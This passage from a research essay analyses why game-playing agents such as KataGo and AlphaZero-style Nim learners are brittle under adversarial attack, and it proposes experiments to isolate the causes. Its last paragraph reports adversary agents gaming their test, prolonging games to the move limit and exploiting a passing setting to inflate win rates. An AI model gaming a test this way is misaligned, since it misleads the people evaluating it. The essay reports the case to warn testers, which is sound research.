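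The distance to the capture is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues examined six positions where the capture was only three moves away. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all six. It found a correct move in two of them with 50,000 visits and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it still chose a losing move with 1 million visits but found a correct one with 2.5 million. Low priors on the important moves could explain why such short traps took so much search, as in the five-heap Nim position.

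Ring attacks can beat deep search even when the adversary never trained against it. The adversary that used large rings trained against at most 1,024 visits, but it still won 56% of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. Its strategy works against the larger search because KataGo's mistake about rings extends over enough moves.

The cause of a mistake doesn't determine how many moves pass before the damage appears. Missing examples very likely caused the gift error, which search handles well because the damage appears quickly. They could also cause an error whose damage appears thirty moves later, and search would help little against it. That rings survive millions of visits shows that KataGo's priors and value estimates stay wrong over a long sequence of moves, but rare training positions, a hard rule or an unsuitable network could each have made them wrong.

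## What the controlled experiments on Nim isolate

An AlphaZero-style agent might play Nim badly because its network cannot learn the nim-sum, or because it learns too little from its own games. Zhou and Riis ran two experiments to separate these causes. One uses Nim without the network, and the other keeps the network but changes the game so that parity no longer matters.

### Lookup tables in place of the network

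A lookup table has a separate entry for every position, and the five-heap board has only 3,840 positions. The table can hold any rule, including the nim-sum, because similar positions can have completely different entries. For the same reason, it cannot generalise, so the entry for [1, 3, 5, 5, 9] gives no information about [1, 3, 5, 5, 8].

When tables replaced the policy and value networks, accuracy on five heaps reached about 80%. For choosing moves, this was about twice the network's accuracy, which implies that the network's was around 40%. Both are far better than chance, since only 11% of the legal moves in the 3,840 positions (5,184 of 48,000) are winning moves.

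This is fairly good evidence that the network was at fault. The table agent found a winning move in most positions, so its games must have contained enough information for it to learn those moves. But each agent learned from its own games, and a better policy produces better games, so the table agent may have had better data as well as a better way of storing it.

A table can represent any rule, so the 20% it got wrong must come from the training, either because some positions were too rare or mislabeled, or because the run was too short. So even on the smallest board, the network cannot be the only cause of error.

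The value results are less helpful. Zhou and Riis describe the table's value accuracy as close to the network's, though their graph shows the network somewhat ahead, at about 90%. If parity were a barrier to the value network at this size, replacing the network with the table should have improved the score, but it did not. Neither score shows that the agent had learned the rule, because calling every position a win would be right 90% of the time. The table could score below 90% if self-play never reached some positions, because their entries would keep their starting value. If that value is zero, it counts as wrong whichever player is winning.

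### Nim with separate heaps

In the second experiment, each player owns some of the heaps and may take counters only from those. This makes the game partisan, meaning that the players have different legal moves. The network learned optimal play within ten iterations, and Zhou and Riis take this as evidence that their algorithm works and that it fails in ordinary Nim because of parity.

The partisan game is also easier in other ways. A player who cannot move loses, so the best policy is always to take a single counter, from any heap the player owns, because this makes the player's supply last longest. If the player to move owns $a$ counters and the opponent owns $b$, the player to move wins exactly when $a > b$. A network could learn this policy without reading the board, except to know which moves are legal. In ordinary five-heap Nim, a winning position has on average 1.5 winning moves among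 about 12.6 legal ones, and changing one counter can alter which moves win.

Judging who is ahead is easier too, since it only requires comparing two totals. A network that counts only some of the heaps will still do better than chance, so training can improve an incomplete rule step by step.

Early games are also more informative in partisan Nim than in ordinary Nim. Suppose there is a heap of three and a heap of one, and in the partisan version the player to move owns the heap of three. That player wins both versions with correct play. If both sides move at random, the same player wins the partisan game two times in three, so most of the labels are right, but wins ordinary Nim exactly half the time, so the labels don't indicate who wins with correct play.

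The partisan result is a useful check that the code works and that the network can learn something quickly. But changing the rules removed parity, the need to read the board, and much of the label noise together, so the result cannot isolate the effect of parity.

### Why early games of Nim teach so little

The even split in that example holds for almost every Nim position. If at least one heap has two or more counters and both players choose among the legal moves at random, each wins with probability exactly one half.

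In random play, a move eventually reduces any heap of two or more counters to either one or none, with equal probability. If one counter remains, the game lasts one move longer. The total number of moves is therefore as likely to be odd as even, whatever happens in the other heaps, and this decides who takes the last counter.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so its results are almost no guide to who should have won, except in positions where no heap has more than one counter. Those make up 32 of the 3,840 positions on the five-heap board and 128 of the 645,120 on the seven-heap board. Search helps near the end of a game, where it can reach the finish and get exact results. Good labels have to spread backwards from there, so the results of earlier positions become informative only after the agent has learned to play the last few moves well.

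In chess, a player who is a queen ahead tends to win even when both sides play badly, so weak games still produce useful labels. The poor labels in Nim come partly from the structure of the game, and a defender of the task-structure explanation can fairly count them as support. But the difficulty would then lie in what self-play can teach rather than in what the network can represent. The table agent began with equally uninformative games and still reached about 80%, so enough good labels spread on five heaps.

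### What changes when heaps are added

The network did worse on six heaps than on five, and worse again on seven. Adding heaps makes the rule harder, but it also spreads the training data much more thinly.

The table below assumes that each run had 500 iterations of 100 games.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Moves per random game | Positions recorded | Records per possible position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
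| 5 | 3,840 | 10 | 500,000 | 130 |
| 6 | 46,080 | 13 | 650,000 | 14 |
| 7 | 645,120 | 16 | 800,000 | 1.2 |

Some of these inputs are more certain than others. Zhou and Riis report training on 100 games but do not explicitly say that each iteration used 100 new games, and the guide to their code refers readers to the paper for the settings. The figure of 500 iterations comes from the five-heap run. Under random play, a heap of $n$ counters lasts $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ moves on average, and adding up the heaps gives 10.5, 13.6 and 16.7. The published game lengths are these numbers rounded down. Trained agents may play longer or shorter games.

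On these assumptions, a position on seven heaps gets an average of 1.2 records, about a hundredth as many as one on five. Even if every seven-heap position were equally likely to come up, about 29% of them never would. Real games cover the positions far less evenly, since all 50,000 start from the same position and the agent comes to prefer certain moves. An average of 1.2 records is too low for most positions to turn up several times in training, although Zhou and Riis wrote in an early version of their paper that most would "if all the positions are fully explored".

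The lookup tables succeeded on a board with plenty of data, so their success is limited evidence about the cause of the collapse on seven heaps. With seven heaps, a table would have about one noisy result per position and would learn very little, so any successful learner would have to generalise.

Larger boards differ in other ways too. The lowest digit of the nim-sum is the parity of the total number of counters. Because the network receives each counter as a separate symbol, it must compute parity over up to 25 symbols on five heaps and 49 on seven. Games also last longer, which gives more chances for a blunder to make the label wrong. The search had only about two visits per legal opening move on all three boards, but it had to look further ahead on the larger ones. Both the sampling and the task-structure explanations would predict a decline from five heaps to seven.

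### Parity with wrong labels

In their 2023 study of LSTMs learning parity, Zhou and Riis simulated label noise instead of measuring it in self-play, where too many other things vary at once. They counted a network as successful if its accuracy on test data exceeded 95%.

The share of wrong labels, $\rho$, started at $\rho_0$ and fell as the network's accuracy $x$ rose:

$$\rho = \begin{cases}\rho_0 & \text{if } x \le 0.5\\ 2\rho_0(1 - x) & \text{if } x > 0.5\end{cases}$$

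For example, if 40% of the labels are wrong at the start, 20% are still wrong when the network reaches 75% accuracy. The formula models an agent whose games become more reliable as it learns.

The network could learn with 45% of the labels wrong on strings of 20 symbols, but with only 5% wrong on strings of 100. This is more likely because training could barely find the longer parities than because the wrong labels removed information. Even with correct labels, more of the ten runs failed to learn the parity within the limit of 7.5 million training steps as the strings grew longer. When a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is wrong at random, a learner needs roughly $1/(1 - 2\rho)^2$ times as many examples to get the same information. The network therefore needed about 100 times as many examples at 45%, but only 1.23 times as many at 5%.

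The learner therefore tolerates less noise when the rule is harder, and the two causes multiply each other's effects. The seven-heap board has 55 symbols, including the markers between heaps, which is in the middle of the range that Zhou and Riis tested.

Learning was easier in the simulation than in real self-play in some ways and harder in another. The simulation's errors were random and faded as soon as the network improved, whereas two copies of an agent can keep making the same mistake. A new Nim agent also starts with about half its labels wrong in nearly all positions, more than the network could tolerate even on short strings. But self-play supplies correct labels at the end of the game, where the positions are simplest, and the simulation had no such reliable labels to start from.

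### Seeing the previous position

Riis's experiment on 20 heaps used correct labels and no self-play. The network given only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time, while the one also given the board before the opponent's last move almost always chose one.

The 8% is close to chance. With at most 15 counters in a heap, the nim-sum of a winning position has 15 possible values. A network that always guessed the same value and moved to cancel it would succeed about one time in 15, or 6.7%, if all values were equally common. *NIM*, an online demonstration of the game and these results, also describes the one-board network as staying near chance. One reason it gives is that boards that look very different can have the same nim-sum.

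The other network succeeded even though nearly every test position was new to it. It trained on 800,000 examples, while there are about $10^{24}$ possible boards with 20 such heaps. A network can therefore succeed with thin coverage when the labels are right and it can find the rule. Coverage was much denser on seven heaps, at 1.2 records per position, which counts against an explanation based on coverage alone.

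With the extra board, the network learned only to match the opponent's last change, not to compute long parities. The weakness of matching is that it restores whatever nim-sum the player left last time, whether or not that was zero. Riis gives the example of a game that starts with a single heap of two counters. There is no earlier change to match, so an agent that falls back on taking one counter leaves the last one for its opponent, when it could have won by taking both.

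One memorised move would close this gap for a fixed starting position. On the five-heap board, an agent could learn to open by taking the whole heap of nine and then match every reply. It would be a champion, unbeatable from the starting position without working out a nim-sum, but not an expert, because it would not know what to do after a mistake of its own. Self-play seems able to discover this strategy, but Riis supplied the correct moves in training and leaves self-play for a separate study.

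The networks also differed in size, because the second board added 20,480 weights to the first layer. Riis suggests repeating the comparison with equal numbers of weights. That is worth doing, though the extra weights seem unlikely to have caused the jump from 8% to nearly 100%.

### Playing the game out to find the nim-sum

A network can also manage with only the current board if it has more steps. Riis devised four simple strategies, one for each binary digit of the heap sizes, with fixed amounts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 counters. In each strategy, both sides take the fixed amount from the leftmost heap that is large enough, or one counter from the leftmost nonempty heap if none is. Which side wins shows whether the number of moves was odd or even.

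With heaps of five and three, the results are as follows.

| Amount to take | Moves until the board is empty | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even |
| 2 | 5 | odd |
| 4 | 5 | odd |
| 8 | 8 | even |

The first row's count is even, so the 1s digit of the nim-sum is 0. In each other row, an odd count therefore means that row's digit is 1, and an even count means it is 0. (This would be reversed if the 1s digit were 1.) The nim-sum is 0110 in binary, or 6.

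Riis trained a network to imitate all four ways of playing and tested it on 2,000 boards of 20 heaps, half of them losing. Playing the games out with all four identified the winner on every board, while using only the first gave 76.8% accuracy. The network's results for taking four and taking eight matched the exact ones only about 74% of the time, but it could still classify the boards because a single odd count shows that a position is winning.

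Each move in these games is easy to choose, and the long sequence of moves computes the parity. AlphaZero's search relies on the value network instead of playing games out, and the hard part for a Nim network is judging who is ahead. But Riis used knowledge of the nim-sum to design the four ways of playing. The experiment is evidence of what a network can carry out, and an agent learning from wins and losses would have to invent a similar way of playing by itself.

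A network could also read the heaps one at a time and keep a running nim-sum. The AI researcher John Schulman proposed this in 2017 and reported preliminary experiments with networks that received nim-sums as labels. Riis proved that repeating a small step is enough for perfect play but did not train a network to do it.

### How inherent the difficulty is

According to Riis's results, the difficulty arises when a network of this type has to compute the nim-sum from a single board in a few steps. It is fair to call the difficulty "inherent" to that setup, at least until someone finds a training method that overcomes it, but the word is too strong for impartial games in general.

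This result doesn't rule out the task-structure explanation, because the extra board made the question easier. Changing the input shows which part of the task is hard. Similarly, a pupil who can check a long sum but not work it out has trouble with the calculation.

The evidence is weaker for the seven-heap failure that started the argument. Riis used 20 heaps, wrote their sizes in binary and tested an ordinary feedforward network, whereas the original agent had seven heaps, separate symbols for the counters and an LSTM. A million examples would be more than enough to list every seven-heap position with its correct answer. A network might well learn that board from perfect labels, in which case self-play would be the main cause of the collapse. Riis writes that finding the cause of failures in ordinary training "requires separate experiments".

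### Objections to the original experiments

Zhou and Riis raise some of the main objections themselves. They accept that a new implementation can fail without the method being at fault, and that a proper test would vary many settings, including the network and how the board is presented to it. They also name other types of network they did not try. Their results were sensitive to how much the search explored. Exploration constants of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 all worked poorly, and they switched to a different formula.

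The experiments were small compared with the programs discussed in the paper. The seven-heap run took about 200 hours, much of it spent calculating ratings, on hardware listed in the code's documentation as eight CPUs and one GPU. If the run included 50,000 games, AlphaZero played 420 times as many to learn Go. Nim on seven heaps is a far smaller game, but nobody can tell from a run of this length whether the agent had reached a limit or would have improved as good labels spread from the endgame.

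Zhou and Riis reply that critics can always point to settings nobody has tried, and that science would be impossible if such objections counted. They compare their result to a law of physics, which might also fail at some untested value. This comparison makes the experiments look stronger than they are, because physicists trust a law that has held under very different conditions, while the Nim result rests on one network design and three boards. The sensitivity to exploration is also a specific reason to think other settings might matter.

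The explanation for the failure also changed between versions of the paper. The early version says that the trouble on small boards "is not even due to parity issues", because a parity over seven heaps is easy to learn. The researchers had expected Nim to become unlearnable at around 50 heaps and were surprised when the agent failed at seven. The later version puts much more weight on the network's inability to represent parity. The early explanation fits the result better, since a failure that comes far sooner than the theory predicts probably has another cause as well. But it underestimates the parity problem, because it assumes that the network has already converted each heap to binary, and the network was not given that conversion.

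In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis makes a more modest claim that avoids most of these problems. He says that self-play on Nim can produce an agent that is "competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions". The five-heap agent fits that description, since it opened well but erred two counters away from the start.

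## Experiments that would separate the explanations

If sampling causes the brittleness, training on the positions that self-play missed should reduce it. If the architecture is the cause, a different network should help. If the task itself is hard for this kind of learner, neither change should help much. A good experiment would vary the training positions, the network and the task one at a time, and also test whether the effect of each depends on the others.

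### Adding correct moves to self-play

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) came close to such a test in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They trained agents on Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can find every best move. Chomp is an impartial game played on a grid. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes the rectangle from that square to the bottom-right corner. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

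Kong and colleagues trained one group of agents by ordinary self-play. For another group, they added a term to the loss that pulled the policy network towards the solver's moves, but did not change the search or the value labels. On a 10×11 Chomp board, the ordinary agents found a winning move in 47.4% of the winning positions they met over 60 games. The agents trained with the added term found one in all 793. The gain was smaller on a 9×10 board, from 60.9% to 94.8%, and smaller still in Connect Four, where the share of best moves rose from 78.5% to 84.9%.

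Rare positions cannot explain the ordinary agents' worst mistake, because they made it in the position that starts every game. On both Chomp boards, they opened with a losing move in all 60 games. In a single test game on a 10×10 board, though, an ordinary agent played a winning move whenever it had one. That board has about 185,000 possible positions, twice as many as the 9×10 board, but it also has an easy winning plan, which is to take the square diagonally next to the top-left corner and then mirror the opponent's moves. The simple plan seems to have mattered more than the number of positions.

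The solver labels probably changed the training positions too, because an agent with a better policy plays different games. The agents trained with these labels were still not experts. On the 10×11 board, they found a winning move in only 29 of 35 winning positions reached by random moves. Kong and colleagues accept that they have not isolated the cause. They suggest a comparison with Go-Exploit, which changes where self-play games start, to separate the effect of better positions from that of better labels.

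Their counts also show how unreliable self-play labels can be. On the 10×11 board, the ordinary agents made 537 losing moves from winning positions. After each one, the opponent had a winning position too, but only one player could win, so at least one of the two positions was mislabeled. A position can belong to two such pairs, so at least 269 of the 1,021 winning positions (26%) were mislabeled. Kong and colleagues report a much lower figure, 4.3%, because they counted only losing positions that the player went on to win.

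### A crossed experiment on seven-heap Nim

A new experiment could vary the positions, the labels and the network independently. It would use Zhou and Riis's seven-heap board and 100 visits per move, and train two networks on each of four datasets.

| Positions | Labels | How to make the data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Self-generated | Play ordinary games and keep one random position from each |
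| Self-play | True | Take the same positions in the same order and relabel them with the nim-sum |
| Random | Self-generated | Start each game from a random position and keep only that position |
| Random | True | Take the same random positions and relabel them with the nim-sum |

The groups with true labels play no games and train on positions recorded from another group. This prevents better labels from leading to better positions, as they probably did in Chomp. Each game supplies only one position, because self-play groups that trained on whole games would have far fewer independent labels than the groups with random positions.

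One network would be the original LSTM. The other could be a Deep Sets network, one of the designs Zhou and Riis suggest trying. It applies the same small network to every heap and adds up the outputs, so the order of the heaps doesn't matter. For each binary digit, the total could record how many heaps have a 1 in that position, which is at most seven. The rest of the network would then only have to determine whether each of these small counts is odd or even.

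Each of the eight groups would train on 800,000 positions, roughly the number the original seven-heap run seems to have recorded, and repeat the training at least five times from different starting weights. Another round with eight million positions would show whether a group that failed had reached a limit or was still improving.

Before training, the researchers would set aside a tenth of the 645,120 positions for testing. They would check the policy network's highest-rated move, without search, in the winning positions. They would score the value network by averaging its accuracy on winning positions with its accuracy on losing positions, so that predicting a win every time would score only 50%.

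If true labels help a great deal and random positions hardly help, then self-play would cause the brittleness by teaching the agent wrong answers for the positions it sees, rather than by omitting positions it needs.

### Rings against equally rare fights

Seeding KataGo's training with rings improved its judgement of them, but this does not show whether rings are harder to learn than other rare fights. An experiment could seed ring fights and fights without rings in the same training run, each in 0.1% of games, so that both types get the same compute and network. The run could start from the last official KataGo network before ring training, from December 2022.

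The comparison fights are hard to choose because they should be as rare as rings, and the starting network should misjudge them as often. The losing group should also die after about as many moves, so that the labels are equally reliable. KataGo already evaluates many broken rings correctly, so it would have little to learn from them. Large, ringless groups that are short of liberties are one candidate, since KataGo's network also misjudges some of those.

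KataGo's February 2024 update was an accidental version of this experiment, because it added ring positions and superko gifts together. But Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring adversary against the updated network and no new gift adversary, so the comparison is incomplete.

A program could also count the rings in KataGo's self-play games, which would replace Wu's rough estimate of how rare they are. For each group, it would check whether the stones block every path from some area to the edge of the board, including paths with diagonal steps, and whether that area contains enemy stones. Two months into the seeding, Wu noticed that some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others, so the count and the later tests should record each kind separately.

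If sampling is the explanation, the network should learn rings and the comparison fights after about the same number of examples. If rings take far longer, repeating the run with a different network design would show whether the delay comes from the design or from the task.

### More rings and more varied rings

The next experiment would vary how many rings appear in the network's training games and test the network on kinds of rings that never appear there. It would use the mixed starts of Lanier and colleagues and set β, the share of games that start from ring positions, to 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. A training window of 1.2 million games would then include between 1,200 and 120,000 games with rings.

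The rings could come in three lengths with four shapes of inner group, which makes 12 combinations. Training would leave out one inner shape entirely and three of the other nine combinations, chosen so that each length and each remaining shape still appeared. The omitted combinations would provide two tests of the network, one on familiar parts in a new combination and a harder one on a shape absent from training.

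With β fixed at 1% and the number of ring games held constant, the researchers would also compare training on two, four or six combinations. This would test the objection that the nine rounds of attack and defence supplied many rings but too few kinds. If the error on unseen rings falls as variety increases, the earlier training was too narrow. If the error falls only on the combinations used in training, the network is learning each kind separately.

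The test positions should be ones that people find easy. Tseng and colleagues call an agent human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and consistently do much better. A panel of amateurs could apply this standard by solving each position first, without being told that it contains a ring. An agent's failure on positions that confuse the panel would reflect the difficulty of Go rather than brittleness.

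### Exact answers on boards with room for rings

In Go, researchers usually have to rely on a stronger search for the right answer, and that search may make the same mistake as the agent. Boards small enough to solve exactly would avoid this problem, but they are too small for the attacks. Tseng and colleagues cite Wu's view that 8×8 Go is only "tentatively" solved. Their adversaries' special attacks succeeded only on boards of 11×11 or larger, and one of them needed a 15×15 board.

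A solver only has to solve the part of the board still in dispute, however. A program could generate late positions on an 11×11 or 13×13 board in which every other group is settled and only about ten empty points around the ring are still contested. A conventional search could then follow every line until one side captured the other or made two eyes. Leaving out kos would avoid complications from the superko rule. The transformer misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board, so useful positions exist at this size.

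Each position with a ring would be paired with a copy in which one changed stone breaks the loop. The program would keep only pairs with the same correct result, so a network that predicted different winners for the two positions would be wrong about one of them.

These positions could also be used to test Wu's theory that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. If information moves one stone per layer, it needs 16 layers to travel round a ring of 16 stones. A network with fewer layers could make other mistakes about the ring, but it could not count the same liberties again on a second lap. The researchers could train networks of 8, 16 and 32 layers on the same positions, without the shortcut that lets KataGo combine information from the whole board. If the 8-layer network overrated closed rings as much as the others did, repeated counting could not be the cause.

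### Repairing one part of the search

When a search picks a losing move, the error may come from the prior or the value network. Researchers can test this in Nim by replacing each one. They would run four searches from the same position: one with the trained network, one with equal priors for all legal moves, one with true values from the nim-sum, and one with both replacements.

In the position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], the winning move received about nine of 4.2 million visits. The position has 23 legal moves, so an equal prior would give each move 4.3%. With that prior, the winning move would receive about 2,000 visits if it still looked 0.25 worse than its rivals. That is a large increase, but still only one visit in 2,100. The share would be higher if those visits showed that the move wins.

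True values should work much faster, because a value of +1 on the move's first visit would have made the search prefer it immediately. In this position, the poor value estimate therefore did more harm than the low prior. At the start of the seven-heap game, the priors are already almost equal, so flattening them should change nothing.

In Go, the solver for small ring fights could supply the true values. A uniform prior alone would spread the search over too many useless moves. Mixing a smaller share of it into the trained prior would be better, first only for the move about to be played and then deeper in the tree.

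If a flatter prior is enough, the search was missing moves it could have evaluated correctly, which fits the sampling explanation. If only true values help, the error is in the value network and could come from rare positions, a hard task or an unsuitable design.

### Editing the network's liberty counts

If Wu's theory is right, the network internally computes a liberty count that is too high when a large group forms a loop. Wu had no direct evidence of such a count inside KataGo.

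Researchers could start by looking for the liberty count inside the network with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, fitted to predict a known quantity. They would fit the probe to liberty counts in ordinary groups and then apply it to rings. If a ring has four liberties and the probe gives eight or twelve, that would support the theory. But *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) points out that probing is "fundamentally a correlational method", so the network may hold the count without using it.

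The next step would be to change the internal values until the probe gives the right count, then check whether the network now rates the ring as doomed. Similar edits have worked in smaller networks. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) edited a network's internal record of an 8×8 board, then compared its predicted legal moves with the moves the edited board allows. The predictions had almost no errors in 1,000 test cases. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also used interventions to check that a network trained on the board game Othello uses the board position it encodes.

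Another method, activation patching, copies a network's internal values for one position into its calculation for another. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) applied it to Leela Chess Zero, so it works on strong game programs. For rings, researchers would copy values from a position with a broken ring into the calculation for the matching position with a closed ring, one layer at a time, to find where the error begins.

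The experiment would need several types of edit, because the choice of replacement values can change the conclusion. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model's hidden reasoning, used six types for this reason. For rings, the edits could use average values, values from another ring with the same number of liberties, and random changes of the same size. The researchers should also edit the count of a distant, unrelated group. If that improved the estimate just as much, the ring edit would be shifting the general forecast of who is winning, not correcting the ring.

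If the probe finds the correct liberty count but the network still rates a doomed ring as safe, miscounted liberties are probably not the cause. The same steps could then test Wu's other suggestion, that the network counts part of an eye more than once.

### What each explanation predicts

All six experiments are new proposals, though most use a published method. The table gives the results expected if each explanation were the main cause.

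| Experiment | Published basis | Sampling | Task structure | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed Nim | Board and search from Zhou and Riis | Random positions reduce the error in both networks | Error stays high in all eight groups | One network learns and the other fails on the same data |
| Equally rare fights | Seeding by Wu | Rings and other fights improve equally fast | Rings improve more slowly in every network | Rings improve more slowly in some networks only |
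| More and varied rings | Mixed starts from Lanier and colleagues | Error on unseen rings falls with more or more varied rings | Error on unseen rings stays high in every network | Error on unseen rings depends on the network |
| Exact small fights | Exact solvers, as in Kong and colleagues | Error depends on how often training included the shape | Closed rings stay hard for every network, however common | Error on closed rings depends on depth or design |
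| Repaired search | None | A flatter prior is enough | Only true values help, for every network | Only true values help, and only some networks need them |
| Edited liberty counts | Probes and edits in other game networks | Ring training corrects the count without a new design | Ring training does not correct the count in any network | The count is too high in closed rings, and correcting it corrects the estimate |

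The last two experiments are better for finding which part of the agent fails than for showing why it came to fail. They would be most useful on networks already used in one of the first four.

### When both causes are necessary

The two explanations may be compatible. Suppose the experiment with equally rare fights also included a run in which both types of fight were common, and produced these invented error rates.

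| | Common in training | Rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fights without rings | 3% | 5% |
| Ring fights | 6% | 48% |

Rarity adds 2 points to the error on ordinary fights and 42 to the error on rings. Rings add 3 points when fights are common and 43 when they are rare. The error is therefore 45 points higher on rare rings than on common ordinary fights, and removing either cause would eliminate nearly all of that difference. The main effect of each factor, which is the average difference it makes, is 22 points for rarity and 23 for rings. These averages could be misread as showing that removing either cause would solve only half the problem.

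Rarity would raise the error rate by 42 points for rings but only 2 points for ordinary fights, an interaction of 40 points. Nearly all the added error would appear only when a fight is both rare and a ring, so removing either cause would nearly eliminate it. Making rings common would remove 42 of the 45 points above the lowest error rate, and replacing the rings with ordinary fights would remove 43. By this measure, sampling would be 93% responsible and the ring shape 96%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because both causes were necessary for the same errors, so there would be no correct way to divide the blame.

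Learning parity gives a real example. Abbe and colleagues proved their result by showing that each relevant bit provides a training signal proportional to

$$\mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the number of bits in the parity and $\mu$ is the average value of a bit, with bits written as +1 and −1. If both values are equally common, $\mu$ is 0. If −1 occurs only 10% of the time, $\mu$ is 0.8.

| | Balanced bits ($\mu = 0$) | Lopsided bits ($\mu = 0.8$) |
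|---|---|---|
| Rule that depends on one bit | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Parity of six bits | 0 | 0.12 |

Comparing the two rules on balanced bits seems to show that the task is the problem, because the one-bit rule gives a strong signal and the six-bit rule gives none. Changing only the data seems to implicate sampling instead, because the six-bit rule then gives a signal too. The same change weakens the signal for the one-bit rule, so no mix of data is best for every task.

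The crossed Nim experiment could also show the opposite pattern, in which the LSTM fails on all the data and the Deep Sets network succeeds only on random positions with true labels. A researcher who changed only one factor would then find almost no effect and might wrongly dismiss that factor. Only testing every combination would show that the agent needed several changes at once.

Whether an interaction appears can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If rarity raises one error rate from 2% to 4% and another from 20% to 40%, the increases are 2 and 20 percentage points, but both rates double. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

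### How robustness tests can mislead

A defence can look effective just because it used more compute. Every group should therefore get the same total, but that total depends on which training is counted. Tseng's ninth adversary used 26% as much compute as the KataGo network if the network's total includes the earlier adversaries it trained against, and 33% if it includes only KataGo's own training. An experiment should report both totals and compare groups at several points during training.

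Search effort needs a similar check. Three of Tseng's adversaries used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, so they might have won by searching more. They still won between 13% and 29% of games when they did no search, which largely rules this out.

A defence may also work by making the agent worse at ordinary Go. The network from the nine rounds was 107 Elo points weaker than the original. A weaker agent may build fewer large groups and so offer fewer targets, or lose games that don't involve rings. Researchers could give the weaker network more visits until the two networks were equally strong, then compare how well they resist attacks.

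Equal playing strength also matters when comparing architectures, because both networks that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch became more vulnerable as they improved. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower strength than the transformer, which suggests the transformer may be slightly more robust. Comparing the networks at unequal strengths could easily have hidden this difference.

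Adversaries can get stuck on one attack. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from a copy of KataGo itself, its win rate did not change for 50 million training steps, although other starting points worked. Another adversary won only 3% of games after its opponent suddenly became much harder to beat, and training improved when the researchers restarted it against an opponent with only four visits. Experiments should therefore test each defence against several adversaries with different starting points and training schedules.

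Researchers can also search for weaknesses without training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to collect many different successes instead of refining a single best one. MADRID could look for many kinds of ring position that an agent misjudges, but researchers would still need an adversary to show that an opponent can reach those positions in a real game.

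Failing to find an attack is weak evidence of robustness. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. Two of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the network from the nine rounds stalled at win rates of 4% and 5% when the network used 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped there might have declared the network safe at that setting, but the ninth adversary won most of its games against it with the same number of visits.

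A positive control would show how much a failed search means. Researchers could run the same search against networks with a known weakness and record how often it succeeds. If one run in three finds the weakness, as happened with this network, a single run has a two-thirds chance of missing a weakness that exists. Eight independent runs would be needed to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%.

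High win rates also need checking, because an adversary may exploit the test itself. While learning the gift attack, one adversary began using ko fights to prolong games to the move limit, where the score might favour it before the game was really over. At one point 59% of its games ended this way, and it stopped only after the researchers made reaching the limit worse than losing. Another adversary passed for its first few moves. When it played Black, this worked only because a KataGo setting stopped the program from passing in reply and winning at once. A Go player should therefore review a sample of the games before anyone counts the wins as evidence about rings.
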